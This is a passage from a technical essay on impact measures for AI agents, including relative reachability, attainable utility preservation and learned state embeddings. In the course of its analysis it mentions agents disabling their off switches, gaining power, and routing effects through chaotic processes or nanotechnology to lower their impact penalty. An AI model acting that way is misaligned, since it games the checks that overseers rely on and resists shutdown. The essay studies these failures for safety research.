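Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. It becomes infinite if anything possible under the first distribution is impossible under the second. Armstrong and Levinstein reject it because "the AI is running" has probability 1 under X and 0 under ¬X, which makes the divergence infinite.

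Sorting worlds into cells makes the divergence finite only if every cell is possible both with and without the AI. If one cell has probability 0.001 with the AI and zero without it, the divergence from the first distribution to the second is still infinite, even though that cell adds only 0.0005 to the total variation distance. Armstrong and Levinstein mention Bregman divergences, a family of bounded alternatives, but leave open whether these would work.

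They also consider comparing only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their variance and number of peaks. An AI that has optimised the future for its own goal might make the future far less uncertain, which would change the shape. This avoids matching worlds with the AI to worlds without it, but it loses information about which worlds are likely. Suppose the baseline gives "intact, a" a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three microstates 0.1. If the robot's act swaps the probabilities of "intact, a" and "broken, a", the list of probabilities changes only in order. Measures such as variance also need a distance between worlds, which brings back the problem of choosing one.

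Undetectability is their most original alternative. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London but nobody could now tell from all the surviving evidence whether this person had existed, the person probably had very little impact. For an AI, let b be the information available before it is switched on, and let g be an event at some later date, perhaps fifty years on. The AI has low impact if P(g | X, b) and P(g | ¬X, b) are nearly equal for such events. An ideal reasoner would calculate these probabilities from all the evidence. The AI can only estimate them, so R is the gap it expects between them.

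An ideal reasoner with all the evidence might always find some trace of the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine giving the reasoner a random fraction ρ of the evidence, and ask how large ρ must be before the evidence is more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A tiny sample should be enough if the AI has rebuilt the planet, but the reasoner may need nearly all the evidence if the AI has made only a few paperclips. Their formula sets R equal to the smallest sufficient fraction, but that fraction rises as the impact falls, so a penalty would have to use something like 1 − ρ.

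Undetectability also depends on the description, because sampling a fraction of the evidence requires dividing the evidence into items. If one record in an archive reveals the AI, and the reasoner receives each record with probability 10%, the chance of receiving that record is 10%. With ten copies of it in the archive, the chance of receiving at least one is about 65%. The wording of the question matters too. Nobody can now establish whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper who had exactly 100,000 hairs at midnight on 1 January 1888, but that doesn't make the killer's impact small. Armstrong and Levinstein expected the formal version to avoid the wording problem, since it compares the probabilities of later events and doesn't depend on a description of a person.

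### Planetary orbits and close elections

Naiff and Goel use the thought experiment about planetary orbits to reject the idea that physics could supply the cells if the measure ignored atoms and kept large objects such as animals, mountains and planets. Planets are large objects, so the shift in their positions a billion years from now would count as an enormous impact. Comparing probabilities doesn't solve this, because the thought experiment supposes that the AI can estimate the shift. If the new positions are certain to fall in different cells, the orbits alone bring the total variation distance to 1, its maximum, and killing everyone would not increase it.

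A designer could exclude the shift in the planets' orbits by ending the comparison after a century, or by dividing the planets' positions into ranges so wide that the shift doesn't change the recorded range. But the time limit would also exclude the harm from poison that an AI buried in containers that last two hundred years. Choosing a sensible time limit or range requires knowing which changes people would mind, which is roughly Naiff and Goel's conclusion.

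Chaos creates a different difficulty because it can amplify a tiny difference until it affects the variables people care about most. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. Any reasonable list of questions would include who won the election, so coarse-graining cannot hide the difference. But many trivial events could have swung such a close vote, and it seems wrong to call the choice of breakfast a high-impact act. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask what anyone could have predicted beforehand. If Alice's chance of winning was about 50% with either breakfast, the impact was about zero.

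Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a work in the philosophy of science, offers some support for this answer. It analyses a butterfly whose wingbeat in Brazil precedes a tornado in Texas a month later. A tornado at a particular place and time is very unlikely, so if the butterfly had not flapped, this one would almost certainly not have occurred. Yet the probability of a tornado is practically the same whether or not the butterfly flaps. Both statements are true because slightly different wingbeats lead to different weather, so that changing almost any event in the distant past amounts, in Park's phrase, to re-rolling the dice. The proportion of precise ways of flapping that lead to a tornado is about the same as the proportion of precise ways of keeping still that do.

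Park's result depends on describing both events coarsely. In the deterministic systems Park considers, the exact wingbeat and the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere determine whether the tornado occurs, so its probability given both is 0 or 1. The equality also holds exactly only as time goes to infinity, although the difference becomes negligible much sooner. In the election example, the few hours between breakfast and the vote may not be long enough, but the probabilities stay equal because the AI knows so little about how breakfast affects this voter.

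### The 2012 argument about hurricanes

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had already argued about chaos in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Yudkowsky objected that a penalised AI might spread nanotechnology over the world to cancel its own butterfly effects and keep every coarse variable on its expected course. Christiano replied that the AI could always choose to do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1 and spreading nanotechnology reliably incurs a penalty of at least 1, the AI gains nothing by spreading it. Yudkowsky answered that even an AI in a sterilised box would cause butterfly effects, because its circuits move electrons and physics magnifies such differences.

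Christiano responded that these effects barely alter any probabilities. Suppose a hurricane occurs if an odd number of a million small events happen, and the AI controls one of them. Changing that event always changes whether there is a hurricane. But if even one of the others is a fair coin toss as far as the AI can tell, the probability of a hurricane is 50% whatever the AI does. Partial knowledge gives the AI little more influence. If the AI can predict each of the other events independently with 90% confidence, its own event changes the probability by about 11 percentage points when there are ten others, and by about two in ten billion when there are a hundred.

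The commenter wedrifid then offered a case that doesn't involve weather. Someone asks an AI whether a computer program will ever halt. The answer amounts to a proof of a theorem that leads to new physics and then a new way of producing energy, and the AI can foresee roughly what will follow. Refusing to answer may have even larger effects, because the refusal shows how important the answer is. Yudkowsky said that one predictable case like this was enough to defeat the hope that such effects always average out. In his own example, an answer predictably causes a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI then goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

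Christiano had already proposed a narrower coarse-graining in his first reply to Yudkowsky. It counts only what happens outside the AI's box during the next hour, and Christiano thought these objections did not apply to it. After half an hour, the operators destroy everything in the box except the stored answer, which they read once the hour is over. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure added to a one-hour time limit, a short answer and a destroyed computer. Christiano described the proposal as a formal version of "stay in the box" and was more doubtful than Armstrong that a generally useful measure was possible.

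Christiano seems to have been right that effects the AI cannot predict need not dominate a penalty based on probabilities. Yudkowsky and wedrifid also seem to have been right that some important side effects are predictable, and a designer still has to decide which of those count.

### The price of counting only predictable effects

Naiff and Goel apply the same reasoning to ordinary life. Lifting a finger may disturb the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born and the future takes a different course. People don't count this as a side effect of lifting a finger, because nobody could have foreseen it. Naiff and Goel conclude that any measure of low impact should count only predictable effects.

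In the room with four microstates, the robot's uncertainty can replace the designer's choice of cells. Suppose the robot cannot predict the dust at all, so that patterns a and b are equally likely whether it walks past, breaks the vase or stays switched off. On the full description, walking past now scores 0 and breaking the vase scores 1, the same scores as on the division by vase, even though nobody has merged any cells. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly say that an AI's limitations make their approach easier.

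Comparing probabilities also answers Arbital's objection to penalties on physical change, which is that if every act already moves all the air in the atmosphere, an AI might as well cause a hurricane on purpose. Suppose a hurricane has a 1% chance of striking a certain city this month. Sneezing leaves that chance at 1%, while steering a hurricane there raises it by 99 percentage points, to 100%.

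The effect that the designer wants is usually predictable too. An AI about to cure a disease can foresee that the death rate will fall, and that alone may bring the score close to its maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt the AI's output. If the AI sends a message O, the penalty compares P(V<sub>w</sub> | X, O) with P(V<sub>w</sub> | ¬X, O), which both assume that O was sent. A random generator sends a message when the AI is off, so that the comparison makes sense. The penalty then covers everything except the message, which they stress can still be very dangerous.

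Arbital objects that counting only foreseeable effects might permit an AI to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Whether it does depends on which questions the measure uses to describe the outcome. Suppose a leak will kill exactly ten of a town's 10,000 people, nobody can tell which ten, and no one would have died otherwise. If the measure compares each person's fate separately and takes the largest difference, the leak scores only 0.001. If it compares the total number of deaths, the leak scores 1, as it does under the total variation distance over the joint distribution of all the answers. Uncertainty about who will die therefore hides the deaths only if the description leaves out the total.

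Ignorance of the harm itself is more serious. Suppose two robots release the same chemical into a river, and it will kill the fish. One has studied the chemical and knows this, so it scores the act at 1. The other has no data and puts the chance at 2%, so it scores the act at 0.02. No choice of cells raises the second robot's score, because the list already includes the fish and the missing information is about chemistry. The score therefore depends on what the agent knows as well as what it does, and it can change if the agent predicts at a different level of detail. An agent might even deliberately route its effects through a chaotic process to lower its score. A designer could require the robot to test a chemical before releasing it, but would first have to decide which kinds of ignorance are acceptable, such as being unable to predict the dust.

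## Measures based on reachable states and attainable goals

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) score an action by what the agent can still do afterwards. Breaking a vase is serious because the agent can never again produce a room with that vase intact, while switching off a lamp is trivial because the agent can switch it back on. Measures that compare outcomes directly require the designer to decide which differences between worlds count, and by how much. These two measures instead require a list of states the agent might reach or goals it might pursue, and the score depends on that list.

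### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start with how easily an agent can get from one state to another. If N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, the reachability of y from x is

Reach(x, y) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sup>N</sup>]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), E is an average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, reachability is the probability of ever reaching the state under the best policy.

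Relative reachability averages the losses over every state x in the set of states S:

d<sub>RR</sub>(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

The actual state is s, the baseline is b, and |S| is the number of states. Taking the maximum with 0 counts losses and ignores gains. In the grid world with the box, a cruder measure gave both pushes the top score. This measure gives a higher score to pushing the box into the corner, because every state with the box anywhere else becomes unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with this penalty, and the agents took the longer, safer path.

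### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the list of states with a list of goals. In *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. For the i-th of these, Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does nothing but pursue that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

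Penalty(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

r(s, a) − μ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where r is the task reward and μ is the penalty scale, as before. One option for Scale(s) is the sum of all the Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅). Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten then leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding 1 to every reward lowers it, even though no goal's ranking of plans has changed. The other option is to divide by the penalty for some mild action, which avoids this.

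AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing, so disabling its off switch increases what it can achieve. In both papers, some agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. They generated 30 auxiliary goals by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1. The version that planned ahead completed its task without wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. It also did not put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and it let itself be switched off. In one environment, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues concluded that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, so preserving some tends to preserve others that nobody listed.

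This is encouraging, but we learn little from it about the choice of description. The states in these worlds recorded only a few things, such as the positions of the agent and the crate, so almost any random goal would depend on something the designers cared about. The tests also do not show that goals work better than states. Relative reachability failed two of the five, but Turner and colleagues attributed this to its baseline and to the fact that it does not penalize gains in reachability. They expected it to pass all five if it followed AUP on both points.

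### One formula for both

Krakovna and colleagues put the two measures into a common form, which they call a value-difference measure:

d<sub>VD</sub>(s, b) = Σ<sub>x</sub> w<sub>x</sub> f(V<sub>x</sub>(b) − V<sub>x</sub>(s))

Each x is a source of value, V<sub>x</sub>(s) is how much of it the agent can obtain from state s, w<sub>x</sub> is a weight, and f determines how gains and losses count. In relative reachability, x runs over states, V<sub>x</sub> is reachability, every weight is 1/|S|, and f keeps only losses. In AUP, x runs over goals, V<sub>x</sub> is the most reward the agent can obtain, and f takes the absolute value. If each goal gives a reward of 1 on first arrival at one particular state and 0 otherwise, attainable reward equals reachability.

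Naiff and Goel write AUP in the same notation as the older feature lists, with the value of Q<sub>i</sub> as the i-th feature. AUP is still a distance between two lists of numbers, but each number now measures how well the agent could do at a particular goal, so choosing the variables means choosing the goals.

### What these measures no longer depend on

Relative reachability solves the recoding problem, in which rewriting the feature list reversed the ranking of act A (breaking the vase) and act B (breaking the vase, shutting the door and turning off the lamp). Without discounting, both acts score 0.5 under either list, because each makes the four states with an intact vase unreachable, and the robot can reopen the door and relight the lamp. The two lists distinguish the same eight states, and reachability depends only on which states exist and how actions lead from one to another. Switching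 from pascals to hectopascals makes no difference either. AUP has the same advantage if the designer translates the goals along with the states.

The designer's choice of time step can still affect reachability. With γ = 0.99, halving the time step turns ten steps into twenty and lowers the same state's reachability from 0.90 to 0.82. Raising γ to about 0.995 corrects this.

Dividing up actions causes a similar difficulty. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced AUP, Turner adds up the penalties for the separate actions in a plan. Suppose the first half of a movement raises the agent's ability to achieve some goal by 0.1 and the second half lowers it by 0.1. The total penalty is zero if the movement is treated as one action and 0.2 if it is treated as two. Turner pointed out that a finer division can never lower the total, and later reported a reformulation that seemed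 to remove the effect.

### Splitting one state into several

The set of states itself is harder to deal with. Suppose a room is described only by whether the vase is intact and whether the lamp is on. The robot can switch the lamp on or off, and can break the vase but not mend it. It can reach all four states while the vase is intact, but only two after breaking it. Without discounting, relative reachability therefore gives breaking the vase a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5.

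If the description distinguishes nine arrangements of the shards, there are two states with an intact vase and eighteen with a broken one. At the start, the robot can reach all twenty because it can choose how to break the vase. If it can also push the shards around afterwards, breaking the vase makes only the two intact states unreachable, and the score is 2/20, or 0.1. If it can't move the shards, it can reach only one arrangement with two lamp settings, so it loses 18 of the 20 states and the score is 0.9.

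Whether a robot can push shards around depends on the robot, not the description. The four-state description gives either robot a score of 0.5, and the extra detail lowers the score for one and raises it for the other. With k arrangements, the two scores are 1/(k + 1) and k/(k + 1), so a million arrangements would bring them very close to 0 and 1. Total variation distance, by contrast, never falls when a designer splits a cell.

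The split also changes how acts compare. Suppose the robot could permanently jam the lamp in the off position. This scores 0.5 in both descriptions because it loses half the states. Breaking the vase also scores 0.5 in the four-state description, but in the twenty-state description it scores 0.1 if the robot can move shards and 0.9 if it cannot. Under the twenty-state description, the robot would therefore rather jam the lamp than break the vase, unless it can move shards, in which case its preference is reversed.

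Something similar happens with a hundred vases. If the description records which vases are intact, breaking one makes half of all the states unreachable and scores 0.5. Breaking ten already scores 0.999, so the other ninety hardly affect the score. If the description records only the number of intact vases, from 0 to 100, breaking one scores about 0.01 and breaking all of them about 0.99. The second description is much closer to what most people would want, unless one vase matters more than the others, as a family heirloom would.

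A designer could try to correct for the split by having the nine arrangements share the weight of the state they came from, which is 1/4 for each of the four original states. For the robot that can move the shards, the score returns to 0.5. For the robot that cannot, it is still 0.94, because this robot has lost the ability to produce eight of the nine arrangements. To get 0.5 for both, the designer would have to decide that the arrangements are interchangeable and measure only whether the robot can reach at least one of them.

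Krakovna and colleagues also note that comparing all pairs of states is practical only in very small worlds, and suggest using a set of representative states instead. This would make the calculation feasible, but the score would then depend on which states a person or learning process selected.

### The same split with random goals

The example carries over to AUP with random goals. Suppose each goal gives every state its own random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. The robot goes to the best state it can reach and stays there, and travel time doesn't reduce its reward. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the expected maximum of one draw, 1/2, and of two draws, 2/3. In general, the expected maximum of n draws is n/(n + 1).

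The robot can expect 4/5 with four states to choose from and 2/3 after breaking the vase, a loss of about 0.13. The other entries are calculated the same way. Every state it can reach after breaking the vase was also reachable before, so no goal becomes easier and the average loss equals the average absolute change.

| | Four states | Twenty states, robot can move shards | Twenty states, robot cannot move shards |
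|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable before breaking the vase | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Reachable afterwards | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average loss over random goals | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.29 |
| Loss for the single goal "vase intact" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by what the robot could have achieved anyway does not help much. The three averages become 0.17, 0.005 and 0.30. Dividing by the penalty for a reference action does not help much either. If that action is jamming the lamp, the penalty for breaking the vase is 1 times the reference penalty in the first column, 0.12 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third.

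The last row is stable because someone chose a goal that ignores how the shards lie. That goal gives a reward of 1 while the vase is intact and 0 otherwise, so breaking the vase lowers the robot's best attainable reward from 1 to 0, whether the shards have nine possible arrangements or some other number.

### Turner and Krakovna on random goals

Turner's 2018 post makes a strong claim about all this. It says that relative reachability is not "ontology-agnostic", because it needs a sensible representation of the world's state and a way of comparing states. AUP gets a tick for being both representation-agnostic and value-agnostic. (A tick covers anything from "probably true" to "provably true", and Turner later wrote, in a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), that the list of requirements behind these ticks should no longer be the guiding star.)

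The claim has two parts. First, each goal in the post scores a history of the agent's actions and observations, not world states, so the agent needs a model that predicts its observations but doesn't need one that specifies which objects exist. Second, Turner suspected that it hardly matters which goals are used for an advanced agent. Resources and freedom of action help with nearly any goal, so a change in the agent's power should change the penalty even if the goals are arbitrary.

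The post also proves that an action which changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal must change its ability to achieve at least one other. If every goal has some weight, the penalty for such an action can't be zero, but the proof doesn't determine how large it will be. The post's ideal version includes every goal a computer could evaluate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight, and the designer has to choose which count for more.

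Krakovna objected on LessWrong in 2019 that random goals would mostly concern things like the positions of air molecules, because most differences between states are of that kind. Turner replied that the version meant for the real world does not reward states at all, and that different arrangements of air molecules would not by themselves change its behaviour. He gave the example of random goals over the pixels of a robot's camera, such as seeing as much blue as possible. If someone paints part of a wall yellow, the robot can look at another part of the room, so its ability to see blue hardly changes.

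Krakovna then asked whether the penalty was meant to be independent of the state. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that it does depend on the state, since an agent that has taken over the world can achieve far more. But he said one can explain that AUP discourages gaining power and making irreversible changes without mentioning particular states. Krakovna agreed that this described the aim but still held that random goals over a finer description would give a different score, because they could assign different values to green and blue vases.

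The example with the shards supports Krakovna on that last point. If each state has its own random reward, splitting states changes the score, and it can change the order of two acts. The air molecules themselves are a less convincing case. Suppose the description also records the air in the room, which takes one of 100 patterns, equally likely and unpredictable at every step. Each random goal now gives a separate reward to every combination of vase, lamp and air. The robot cannot control the air, so over time it receives the average of 100 random rewards, and these averages all lie close to 0.5. The loss from breaking the vase falls from 0.13 to about 0.013. But the loss from jamming the lamp falls by just as much, so dividing by the penalty for a reference action restores the original comparison. (Relative reachability stays at 0.5 without any correction, since every pattern eventually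 comes round again.)

So irrelevant details that the agent can't influence make the penalty small and hard to estimate, but they don't necessarily make it wrong. Details that the agent can influence, or could have influenced before it acted, are a bigger problem. Examples include the shards, the order of books on a shelf, and the names of files on a disk.

Turner also argued that the two measures differ in kind, by comparing the rotation of a distant, forever unreachable shell of the universe with the ruin of everything on Earth except what you personally need to survive. Relative reachability treats the rotation as enormous, because every state the agent could otherwise have reached had the shell in its old position. The rotation doesn't affect people's ability to get what they want, while the ruin badly damages it, so a measure based on attainable goals should instead rate the ruin as the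 larger impact.

This is a good objection to relative reachability over complete physical states, but AUP has the same problem if its goals are also about complete states. Suppose the room with the vase and lamp also contains the shell, which has two orientations and which the robot can rotate only now. Rotating it replaces the four reachable states with four others, each with its own random rewards. AUP's average absolute change is about 0.18 for the rotation, compared with 0.13 for breaking the vase. Relative reachability gives 0.5 for the rotation and 0.25 for breaking the vase. AUP avoids penalizing the rotation only if its goals ignore the shell, and leaving the shell out of the states would fix relative reachability too. One participant in the 2019 exchange made roughly this point, suggesting that relative reachability could get the same benefit from a suitable choice of features.

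Goals over observations leave out the shell because the camera can't see it, but they leave out invisible poisonous gas for the same reason. Such goals can be made random in two ways. The first gives every possible image its own random reward. Each image is then a state, so if the camera can see how the shards lie, the nine arrangements count as separate states. The second uses a randomly weighted sum of the pixels as the reward, as in Turner's example. This is much less sensitive to small differences, but it may also miss the vase, because a robot that can fill its view with a blue rug can still see as much blue after it breaks a blue vase.

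A penalty that detects a takeover but not a broken vase could still be very useful for Turner's main concern, which was advanced agents that gain power. But power also depends on how the environment is described. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines it as the average value an agent can attain over a distribution of goals, and notes that the result is sensitive to the distribution. If every goal rewards being stuck in one particular dead end, that dead end has the most power. The paper proves that, in a precise sense, having more options gives more power for most distributions, but the number of options still depends on how states are described.

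The 2018 post suggests one goal that avoids the counting. This goal gives reward as long as nobody has deactivated the agent. Krakovna agreed that the worry about random goals does not apply to it. Splitting states does not change its score, for the same reason as with "vase intact", but it penalizes breaking the vase only if that affects the chance of shutdown.

### Whether the agent's design settles the list of states

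Critics of the work on power raised the same difficulty about counting states. One suggested that a dead end might be a million states that look alike to us, and then most goals would favour going there. A commenter called Ofer imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no state ever recurs, and the agent has the same power in every state.

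The blog would ruin relative reachability as well. Suppose the robot can wait or walk at each step, and the state records every choice so far. After walking once, it can never reach any of the states it would have reached by waiting. With ten steps in all, it loses 1,023 of the 2,047 possible states, which gives a score of almost exactly 0.5. Any other harmless first step would get the same score. In the real world, physical traces of past actions have the same effect as the blog. Krakovna proposed handling this kind of irreversibility by preserving options instead of exact states. A goal of having vases in the room gets harder to achieve when a vase breaks, even if no exact state ever recurs.

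Turner answered the critics in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal model of an agent's environment, made up of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. Turner's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can end the game. The program receives game screens in a particular format, and that format doesn't distinguish five googolplex different endings, so it would be false to say that this ending is really five googolplex states. Once an engineer has fixed how the agent receives states and issues actions, the environment determines the rest of the MDP.

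The researcher Adam Shimi replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the interface, since a designer could give a Pac-Man agent just three states. Turner answered that the aim was to predict what agents will do, that there need not be one correct architecture, and that a given architecture leaves no further choice. Turner thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding would rarely matter much in practice.

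Turner seems to be right about prediction. If the robot's camera and software distinguish nine arrangements of shards, then breaking the vase scores 0.1 or 0.9, and thinking about the room differently can't change that to 0.5. But the designer of an impact measure chooses the interface, and Turner's argument gives no reason to prefer four states to twenty. Following it may even make matters worse, because engineers usually choose a camera's resolution or a data format to suit the task. A better camera could then unintentionally change the penalty for breaking a vase.

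The score also depends on the agent's abilities. Naiff and Goel call both measures indexical, meaning that they measure impact by what this particular agent can do. A robot with a better gripper may get 0.1 where a clumsier one gets 0.9, although the vase's owner has lost the same thing. Turner's 2018 post treats the agent's abilities as a proxy for ours, which are harder to calculate. This proxy is least reliable when an agent can act through other machines or control its own observations.

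### Choosing the goals

All this makes random goals seem like the wrong choice for ordinary side effects, and their defenders have not relied on them entirely. Turner wrote in a 2018 post that near-term agents will need goals related to what they should be careful about, which on a factory floor might mean goals moderately related to cleaning and stacking pallets. Turner and colleagues suggest training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it has learned about those tasks to measure the impact of a more ambitious one. The robot would then avoid anything that made the earlier tasks easier or harder, without needing a list of specific harms. Krakovna similarly thought that goals covering a broad sample of things people care about might be enough.

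This seems the most promising way to use AUP, but AUP is then no longer value-agnostic. A robot trained on vases, cleaning and widgets has no reason to protect the cat unless the cat affects one of those tasks. The training also has to teach the robot which differences don't matter. If it learned to handle vases from pictures, its goals would depend on whatever information the trained encoder kept.

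Later versions have kept the comparison and changed what it compares. During the 2019 exchange Krakovna asked for a definition of AUP for settings where the agent sees only part of the state. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives one for a single round of interaction. The agent has a probability for each hidden state, and each auxiliary goal assigns every hidden state a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is the average change in the goals' expected values:

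(1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> |E<sub>before</sub>[u<sub>i</sub>] − E<sub>after</sub>[u<sub>i</sub>]|

Here k is the number of goals and u<sub>i</sub> is the value that the i-th goal assigns. If one goal is that the off switch works, and an action lowers the agent's probability that it works from 0.9 to 0.2, that goal contributes 0.7 before averaging. Protecting the switch is sensible, and splitting hidden states does not affect a goal that concerns only the switch. But the goals are again about the world rather than observations, so the designer has to specify the hidden states. Nayebi's proofs do not assume any specific auxiliary goals, but he includes the off switch as a separate, higher-priority term instead of relying on a general penalty to cover it.

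*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. It adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping error rates below a chosen limit. This provides a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which earlier versions of AUP could not offer. The guarantee covers only outcomes that somebody has defined as undesirable, so if the definition leaves out broken vases, breaking a vase does not count towards the limit.

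## Learned representations and what they leave out

Most of the rooms in the examples so far had few enough states for a designer to list, but a robot's camera can produce far too many images for that. Even if every pixel were only black or white, a 64×64 image could take 2<sup>4096</sup> forms, and the robot would hardly ever see the same one twice. Relative reachability over exact images would fail as it did for the student with the blog. Engineers therefore train an encoder, a network E that turns an observation x into a much shorter list of numbers, the embedding z = E(x).

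*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the field's aim as keeping the information that matters for the task and filtering out the rest. In its example of a simulated self-driving car, the encoder should keep the positions and speeds of vehicles, the traffic lights and the pedestrians, but it can drop the colour of buildings and the type of roadside trees. Dropping these details suits the driving task, but a penalty computed from the resulting embedding would be the same for knocking down a rare tree as for knocking down a common one.

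If the penalty is a distance between the embeddings of the actual outcome and the baseline, any change that leaves the embedding the same scores zero, whichever distance the designer picks. AUP misses slightly fewer changes. If its auxiliary goals reward certain embeddings, such a change scores zero only if it also doesn't affect which embeddings the robot could bring about later. A broken vase whose shards block a doorway could still affect the penalty, even if the encoder gives whole and broken vases the same numbers.

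Training, rather than selection by hand, sets the contents of an embedding. It adjusts the encoder to reduce a number called the loss, so what the embedding keeps depends largely on what the loss measures.

### Reconstructing the observation

One common loss uses a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the image from the embedding, and measures the average squared error over the pixels. A short embedding cannot hold everything in the image, so training tends to keep the information that reduces this error most.

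Suppose the image has 4,096 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The vase covers 16 of them, and breaking it changes each by 0.5. If the embedding omits the vase and the decoder always draws it whole, the loss on an image of a broken vase rises by 16 × 0.5² / 4,096, or about 0.001. If one training image in a hundred shows a broken vase, the average rise is about 0.00001. Suppose also that the daylight makes each image 0.05 brighter or darker than average. Omitting the daylight raises the loss by 0.05², or 0.0025, on every image. If the embedding has room for only one of the two, training would favor the daylight, because encoding it reduces the average loss about 250 times as much. A penalty on the distance between embeddings would then discourage the robot from opening the curtains but not from breaking the vase.

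A longer embedding would have room for both, but it can still encode small objects poorly. Researchers often check this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the embedding alone. They usually report its accuracy as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models trained to predict the screens of Atari games. In Breakout, where the player's paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, linear probes recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both models. R² for the ball's horizontal position was 0.85 in one model and 0.81 in the other, and for its height only 0.58 and 0.57.

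The ball decides whether the player survives, but that did not guarantee that the embedding would represent it accurately. The ball is tiny, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same ball has two quite different scores. In Pong, which has fewer objects on the screen, R² for the ball was at least 0.95. Zhang notes that probes on single frames may miss information that a model spreads over several.

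To improve control, engineers often shift the loss towards the pixels that matter for the task. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) weights pixels by how much covering them changes the controller's action, since most of an image is background that the controller ignores. If a controller steers a box and ignores the vase, the vase's pixels get almost no weight. The model would therefore be worse for measuring side effects on the vase, even though it is better for control.

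### Predicting the next embedding

Some researchers remove the decoder altogether. Li (2026) does so in *Contrastive World Models* because irrelevant detail can dominate pixel reconstruction in visually complex scenes. Hauri and Zenke (2026) give a similar reason in *Dreamer-CDP*. Their agent learns by predicting its next representation. On the game Crafter, it performed as well as Dreamer, an established agent that uses reconstruction.

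In its simplest form the loss is

‖f(E(x<sub>t</sub>), a<sub>t</sub>) − E(x<sub>t+1</sub>)‖²

where f predicts the next embedding from the present one and the action a<sub>t</sub>. An encoder that gives every image the same numbers makes this loss zero, so the method needs some additional term to prevent such a collapse. When the researchers behind *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) removed the term that tied their embedding to that of a larger vision model, it collapsed and predicted itself trivially.

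An undisturbed vase doesn't change, so it is easy to predict, and including it in the embedding barely affects the prediction error. Whether the embedding includes the vase therefore depends heavily on the additional term. Drifting dust is unpredictable, so including it raises the error, and training tends to leave it out. For an impact measure, this is an advantage over reconstruction because it removes some of the detail that makes every action look equally large.

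In practice such embeddings can hold a good deal of information about the scene. *LeWorldModel* (LeWM, 2026), which presents a world model of this type, reports that a separate decoder could reconstruct more and more of the scene from the embedding as training went on, although the loss did not require this. But no objective can restore what the sensors miss, such as the invisible gas. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) reports probes for the mass, drag and stiffness of simulated objects. With vision alone, R² was about 0 for all three. In a version that also predicted touch, it was 0.26 for mass, 0.05 for drag and 0.50 for stiffness.

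A variable may barely affect the distance between embeddings even if a probe can read it perfectly. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the position of the robot's arm in centimetres and a second number that is 0.01 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken. A probe can recover the vase's state by multiplying the second number by 100. But breaking the vase moves the embedding a Euclidean distance of only 0.01, while moving the arm by a centimetre moves it by 1. This is the same problem with units as in the example of pascals and share prices, except that here training determines the units.

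Some evidence suggests that this gap between content and distance matters for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares variants of LeWM on a task in which an agent pushes a block into place. Probes recovered the state about equally well from the four variants that had not collapsed, with R² of 0.89 or 0.90, but the variants' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. These experiments tested planning towards a goal and did not include an impact penalty. Still, a designer using distances between embeddings as a penalty should probably not rely on a good probe score alone.

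### Predicting reward

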